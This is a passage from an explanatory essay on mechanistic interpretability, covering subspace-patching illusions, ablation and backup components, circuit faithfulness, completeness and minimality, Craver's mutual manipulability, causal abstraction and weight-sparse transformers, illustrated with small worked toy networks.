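To patch this direction, we run the network with x = 0 and raise the reading to 1 by adding 0.5 to both p and q. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as if x were 1. This result misleadingly suggests that the direction carries x to the output. The direction tracks x because of p and affects the output because of q, and the patch never touches r. Patching the units one at a time would have given the right result, since r is the only unit whose activation from the x = 1 run changes the output.

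This direction is the sum of (1, 0, 0), which does not affect the output, and (0, 1, 0), along which the activations never vary. A defender of subspace patching can reply that if being such a sum makes a result an illusion, then the correct answer, r, is an illusion too. The direction of r, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.5, 1), which does not affect the output because 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, and (0, 0.5, 0), along which the activations never vary.

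The reply shows that we need a further reason to prefer r. We have one if the three units are neurons, because the network applies a ReLU to each of them separately. In a layer with no privileged basis, it is much less clear that r is the real pathway and (1, 1, 0) is not. Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that the network uses the patched subspace, but they don't reject subspace patching.

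### Reading positive and negative results

When ablating a component stops a network from doing something, the network depended on the component's normal activation, given the inputs and replacement value used and the rest of the network as it was. The component may still only support the function, as a battery does, rather than carry it out. To find out which, researchers can work out what else should happen if the component carries out the function, and test a prediction that would fail if it were only a battery. For example, someone who thinks that h2 in the exclusive-or network signals that both inputs are on can set it to 1 when only one is on, and predict that the output will fall from 1 to −1.

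Even a component that passes may pass only in the conditions tested. For example, Joshi and colleagues say that changing a layer's activations to make a model refuse harmful requests might work on the test prompts but not on new ones designed to get round the refusal.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The component may be idle, another component may have taken over its function, or a component that counteracted it may have become less active. Holding later components fixed can reveal a direct effect that they would otherwise offset. Ablating components together can reveal a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Researchers can't test every combination in a large model, so they can rarely rule out backup completely.

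As with h2, exact duplicates of a can differ in their ablation effects, because removing a changes the output only where b is absent. But a copies x whether or not b is present. We can establish this by varying x and recording a's activation, without looking at b or the output.

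## Where a circuit begins and ends

The network's output is a + b − c, where c is active only when a and b both are. We can describe neuron a by itself, but we need b and c to explain why the network still copies x when we remove either a or b. This is why researchers look for circuits as well as single components. The connections among a, b and c are inside the circuit, so an exact duplicate would have them too. In that respect, a circuit could be as independent of its surroundings as a neuron with its own formula.

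Deciding which components belong in a circuit is difficult because nothing in a network's design marks the circuit's boundary. Researchers have to draw it themselves, and they may leave a component out because of facts about the rest of the network.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues, who found the name movers in GPT-2 Small, judged their circuit by three criteria. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the whole network when we ablate everything else. It is *complete* if it includes everything the network uses for the task. Researchers test this by removing the same components from the circuit and the whole network and checking that the two still perform equally well. A circuit is *minimal* if every component in it makes a difference, at least when certain others are missing.

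The three-neuron network shows why we need more than faithfulness. The table gives the output for x = 1, with every neuron outside the proposed circuit set to zero.

| Proposed circuit | Output | Output after also removing a | Output after also removing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c (the whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron a is a faithful circuit by itself, and so is neuron b. Neither circuit is complete, because removing its one neuron stops the circuit but not the whole network. Only a, b and c together are both faithful and complete. Removing a alone changes nothing, but this larger circuit is still minimal because removing a once b is gone lowers the output from 1 to 0.

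Whether a circuit is complete depends on its relation to the rest of the network. If we put a duplicate of a into a network without b and c, the duplicate would be a complete circuit for copying x, although a itself is not. Testing for completeness also takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 20 components has 1,048,576 subsets that researchers could remove, so they usually have to test only a sample.

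### Mutual manipulability

Philosophers of neuroscience have a similar problem with the boundaries of biological mechanisms. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test called *mutual manipulability*. Craver, Glennan and Povich explain in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that a part belongs to a mechanism if some change to the part's activity changes what the whole does, and some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity. Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. To test whether a neuron belongs to the mechanism, we could silence it and see whether the worm still backs up, then touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

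Craver also wanted the test to exclude things that aren't part of a mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his example of blood flow in the brain, which increases when people perform mental tasks. Preventing the increase doesn't stop people from performing the tasks, so Craver concluded that it is not part of the mechanism.

Interpretability researchers do something much like Craver's test when they ablate a component and record its activation on different inputs. But the test examines one part at a time, while completeness concerns a whole set of parts.

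Critics objected that nobody can change what a whole does without also changing its parts, since the whole's activity consists of theirs. Craver and colleagues responded by redefining the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, such as a touch on the head and a backward movement. On their new account, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. They consider the following results enough to establish this:

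1. Preventing the part's activity while supplying the input changes or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the part produces the output.
3. Supplying the input produces both the part's activity and the output.
4. The part's activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as in the third.

The fourth condition would help with the dormant pathway, where a patch changed the output by raising unit q to 0.5. Unit q is always 0 in normal operation, so the experiment wouldn't count as evidence that q belongs to the mechanism.

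Neuron a fails the first condition because b takes over. Craver and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of blood plasma alone. They therefore don't treat a failed test as proof that a part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini object that such a test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't, so we can't use it to draw a boundary.

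They also complain that the new account turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* similarly argues that it reduces this relation to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through something in between. This objection matters less for neural networks, because researchers who look for circuits already measure indirect effects of this kind. The inability to exclude anything is a greater problem, because every circuit would then be the whole network.

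Craver and colleagues also define every mechanism by what it does, an approach that carries over to circuits. On their view, a worm has one mechanism for backing up, another for feeding, and so on, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. A mechanism's boundary also need not match the boundary of a body or a cell. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza similarly notes that the circuits that detect curves in an image classifier form during training and are not predefined parts of the architecture. To individuate a circuit, then, we have to specify a task by saying which inputs and outputs matter. If the circuit is deep inside a network, other components have to connect it to those inputs and outputs.

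### How many circuits pass the tests

Even with a fixed task, more than one circuit may meet the usual criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute exclusive-or, then ran each possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

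They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as "and" and "or", to its neurons. An interpretation counted if the gates' values were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

We can see how this happens in the network with the output h1 − 2·h2, which computes exclusive-or. Across the four inputs, h1's activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we treat any activation above 0 as "true", h1 computes "or". If only 2 counts as "true", it computes "and". Suppose we split h1 into two duplicates, each with an outgoing weight of one half. Exclusive-or is true when "or" is true and "and" is false, and h2 already supplies "and", so we can label both duplicates "or". But we can also label either one "and" and the other "or". All three interpretations give the right answers, though two of them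 assign different functions to exact duplicates.

These interpretations conflict only because we described each neuron as true or false. If we say that each duplicate counts how many inputs are on, we need only one description. Some of the 45,500 interpretations may likewise come from the choice of logic gates, which Méloux and colleagues made so that they could list every possibility. But their method also undercounts, because it leaves out interpretations that assign one gate to several neurons.

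As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

However, Méloux and colleagues counted any circuit that gave the right answers, which tests for faithfulness but not completeness or minimality. In the three-neuron network, this test would count a and b as separate circuits, although neither explains what happens when we ablate it. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that do nothing. Méloux and colleagues reply that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and that one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Their results are strong evidence that faithfulness alone doesn't individuate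 circuits, but weaker evidence that all three criteria together don't.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing exclusive-or and looking for places in the first network that might implement them. This search used a stricter test involving interventions, but it found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

### Causal abstraction

That stricter test comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*, which defines when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones. A mapping translates the network's activations into values of these variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

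For example, one algorithm for exclusive-or calculates "or" and "and", then answers "yes" if the first is true and the second false. Suppose we map "or" to whether h1 is above 0, and "and" to h2. As we saw, the output for (0, 1) falls to −1 if we give h2 its activation from (1, 1). We count this as "no" because it is below one half. The same change in the algorithm makes "and" true while "or" stays true, so the answer is also "no".

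Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, and they measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's across many such interventions. For our network, the outputs match every time.

A variable in an algorithm may not correspond to any particular neurons, so Geiger and colleagues developed a method that learns a rotation of a layer's activations. Researchers then swap values along some of the rotated axes, rotate back and let the network continue. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible transformation is allowed, not just rotations, then under certain conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

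Their theorem rests on fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. A mapping can therefore link each set of activations to the input that produced it, and so to the value the algorithm would give each variable. After a swap, the mapping can supply activations that make the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's steps may therefore exist only in the mapping, which works like a huge lookup table.

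A mapping guaranteed to exist might still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They gave a small network two pairs of vectors and trained it to detect whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. They then compared the network with an algorithm that checks each pair separately. When the mappings were rotations, the match became much worse in the third layer, but with a more flexible mapping it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network represents whether each pair is equal would therefore depend on which mappings they allowed.

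Flexible mappings even worked on networks that couldn't do the task. In the small network, they achieved over 80% agreement while the weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. The algorithm matched even the two smallest models, which never learned the task, and it perfectly matched untrained models of every size.

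Not every algorithm matched in practice. One that copies the first of the four vectors reached only about 50% with every mapping the researchers tried. They think learning this mapping would require a larger network.

### Restricting the mappings or accepting several explanations

Sutter and colleagues don't think researchers should abandon causal abstraction. The theorem doesn't apply if we allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but then we have to assume that the network represents the variables linearly. In one language model, linear mappings became more successful during training as the model's performance improved, which suggests that they measure something real. But they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so even a linear mapping may itself learn part of the task.

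The way networks compute also gives some reason to restrict the mappings. A neuron in the next layer can extract any single axis of a rotation through its weighted sum, but a mapping with eight layers may extract something that no neuron in the network could. Several later layers might together use information stored in a more complicated form, but we would have to study those layers to find out. So which mappings are reasonable for one layer depends partly on what the rest of the network can extract.

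We could also require a mapping to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, and it failed, as we would expect from a lookup table with no entries for those names. This requirement would exclude many trivial matches, but two different algorithms could still both pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter form of faithfulness, in which an explanation's intermediate steps should closely match the network's activations at each layer. This would exclude an explanation that produces the same outputs through different steps. But comparing a step such as "both inputs are on" with a list of activations requires a mapping between them, so we would still have to decide which mappings to allow.

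Researchers may not need a single correct explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Researchers could similarly accept several accounts of a network if they all help predict and control it.

The comparison works only if the accounts make the same predictions. If a is the whole circuit for copying x, ablating a should remove the output. If b is the whole circuit, ablating a should make no difference. An experiment can decide between these predictions, and ablating b then shows that the second proposal is also incomplete. We should accept several explanations only after looking for interventions for which they predict different results.

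### Components that belong to several circuits

Two circuits can also overlap. Suppose we add a second output, h1 − h2, to the exclusive-or network. This output computes "or", since it is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The two circuits contain the same hidden neurons with the same incoming weights, and differ only in their output and the weights leading to it. We therefore can't distinguish the circuits by listing their hidden neurons.

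When both inputs are 1, ablating h2 raises the new output from 1 to 2. If we count anything above one half as "yes", the answer for "or" is still right, so h2 doesn't belong to a minimal "or" circuit. It does belong if we require the output to be exactly 1. The boundary of the circuit therefore depends on how precisely we expect it to reproduce the output.

Attention heads in language models can also serve more than one task. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 Medium used many of the same heads both to predict names in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom and to answer questions about the colours of objects. Hu and colleagues cite this work and a study by Tigges and colleagues as evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across tasks, training and model sizes even when its components change. If so, a circuit's kind may depend more on how its parts are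 organised than on which parts they are.

Reuse makes it harder to separate one circuit from another, but it may make each one easier to identify. When Méloux and colleagues trained their small networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of possible explanations fell as the number of tasks rose to about four. They had expected this, because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons and connections.

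### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can train a network so that its circuits overlap less, instead of looking for separate circuits in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Since each neuron had few connections, the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

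They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that were equally good at predicting code. Ablating only the circuit also severely harmed performance on its task.

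The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron activates on either kind of opening mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

This circuit is easy to understand but not completely isolated. Its two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. Gao and colleagues also found that some, but not all, parts of their circuits had a single meaning across all of the training data. To run a circuit alone, they had to replace the missing parts with average activations from the whole model.

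Their best evidence comes from a circuit that tracks nested lists. To decide whether to write one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model write too few brackets. The complete model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. This is a more demanding test than ablation because the researchers predicted a particular failure on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

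The bracket circuit is less separable than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out other channels and neurons that have another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models.

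Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones.

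They therefore tried to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between it and a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. This suggests that the dense model has something corresponding to the signal, but not that it has an equally separate part, because the researchers had trained the sparse model and the bridges to match the dense model.

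*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have their own interpretation, a far larger fraction than in a dense model. It also notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight with a clear meaning need not belong to only one circuit.

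### Dividing the weights of an ordinary network

Researchers use *parameter decomposition* to look for separable parts in a trained network. Braun and colleagues proposed one version in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed another later that year. As Gao and colleagues describe them, both methods split the network's weights into a sum of simple components and are designed so that only a few of these are responsible for the output on any given input.

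The matrix that stored facts about landmarks can illustrate this. Suppose that it turns the key (1, 0), for the Space Needle, into (2, 1), and the key (0, 1), for Big Ben, into (3, 5). We can write it as

| 2 3 |   | 2 0 |   | 0 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 5** | **=** | **1 0** | **+** | **0 5** |

When the model receives the key for the Space Needle, only the first part of the sum affects the result. We could also split the matrix into two identical halves, but then every input would require both. The methods favour the first kind of split.

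Each of these parts could include a little of many weights instead of being a neuron, head or layer, and two parts could share every weight in a matrix. This might let us separate mechanisms that use exactly the same neurons. But the choice of parts still depends on the inputs. If the model only ever received the two keys together, we would always need both parts and have no reason to separate them.

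Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues tested their methods on small artificial networks. In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treated finding an interpretable way to divide the parameters of dense models as an unsolved problem.

### Nearly separable parts

These methods can be useful without producing completely isolated parts. In 1962, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described systems as *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within their parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. He gave the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach a common temperature, while the rooms take much longer to affect one another. Over a short period, we can predict the temperatures in one room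 without knowing those in the others.

In a neural network, the number of layers plays a similar role to time. Imagine two groups of neurons, each of which passes its signal unchanged to its own group in the next layer and passes 5% of it to the other group. If the second group starts with a signal of 1 and the first with none, the signal in the first group is only 0.05 after one layer. After ten layers it is about 0.52, while the signal in the second group is about 1.11. We could describe the first group quite accurately without the second over one layer, but not over ten.

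Gao and colleagues' sparse models have fewer connections between parts, which should make it easier to study a circuit on its own. But the number of connections doesn't measure how much they matter. One strong connection could have more effect than many weak ones, and a weak one could become important on an unusual input.

Simon's idea also lets us draw a circuit's boundary where its connections to the rest of the network become few or weak, even if they don't stop completely. To do this, we have to compare the connections inside the circuit with those that cross its boundary. An exact duplicate of the quotation-mark circuit would have the same nine connections in any network. But if many other neurons in the new network also fed strongly into its components, the duplicate would no longer be nearly separable, and we would have less reason to draw the boundary in the same place.
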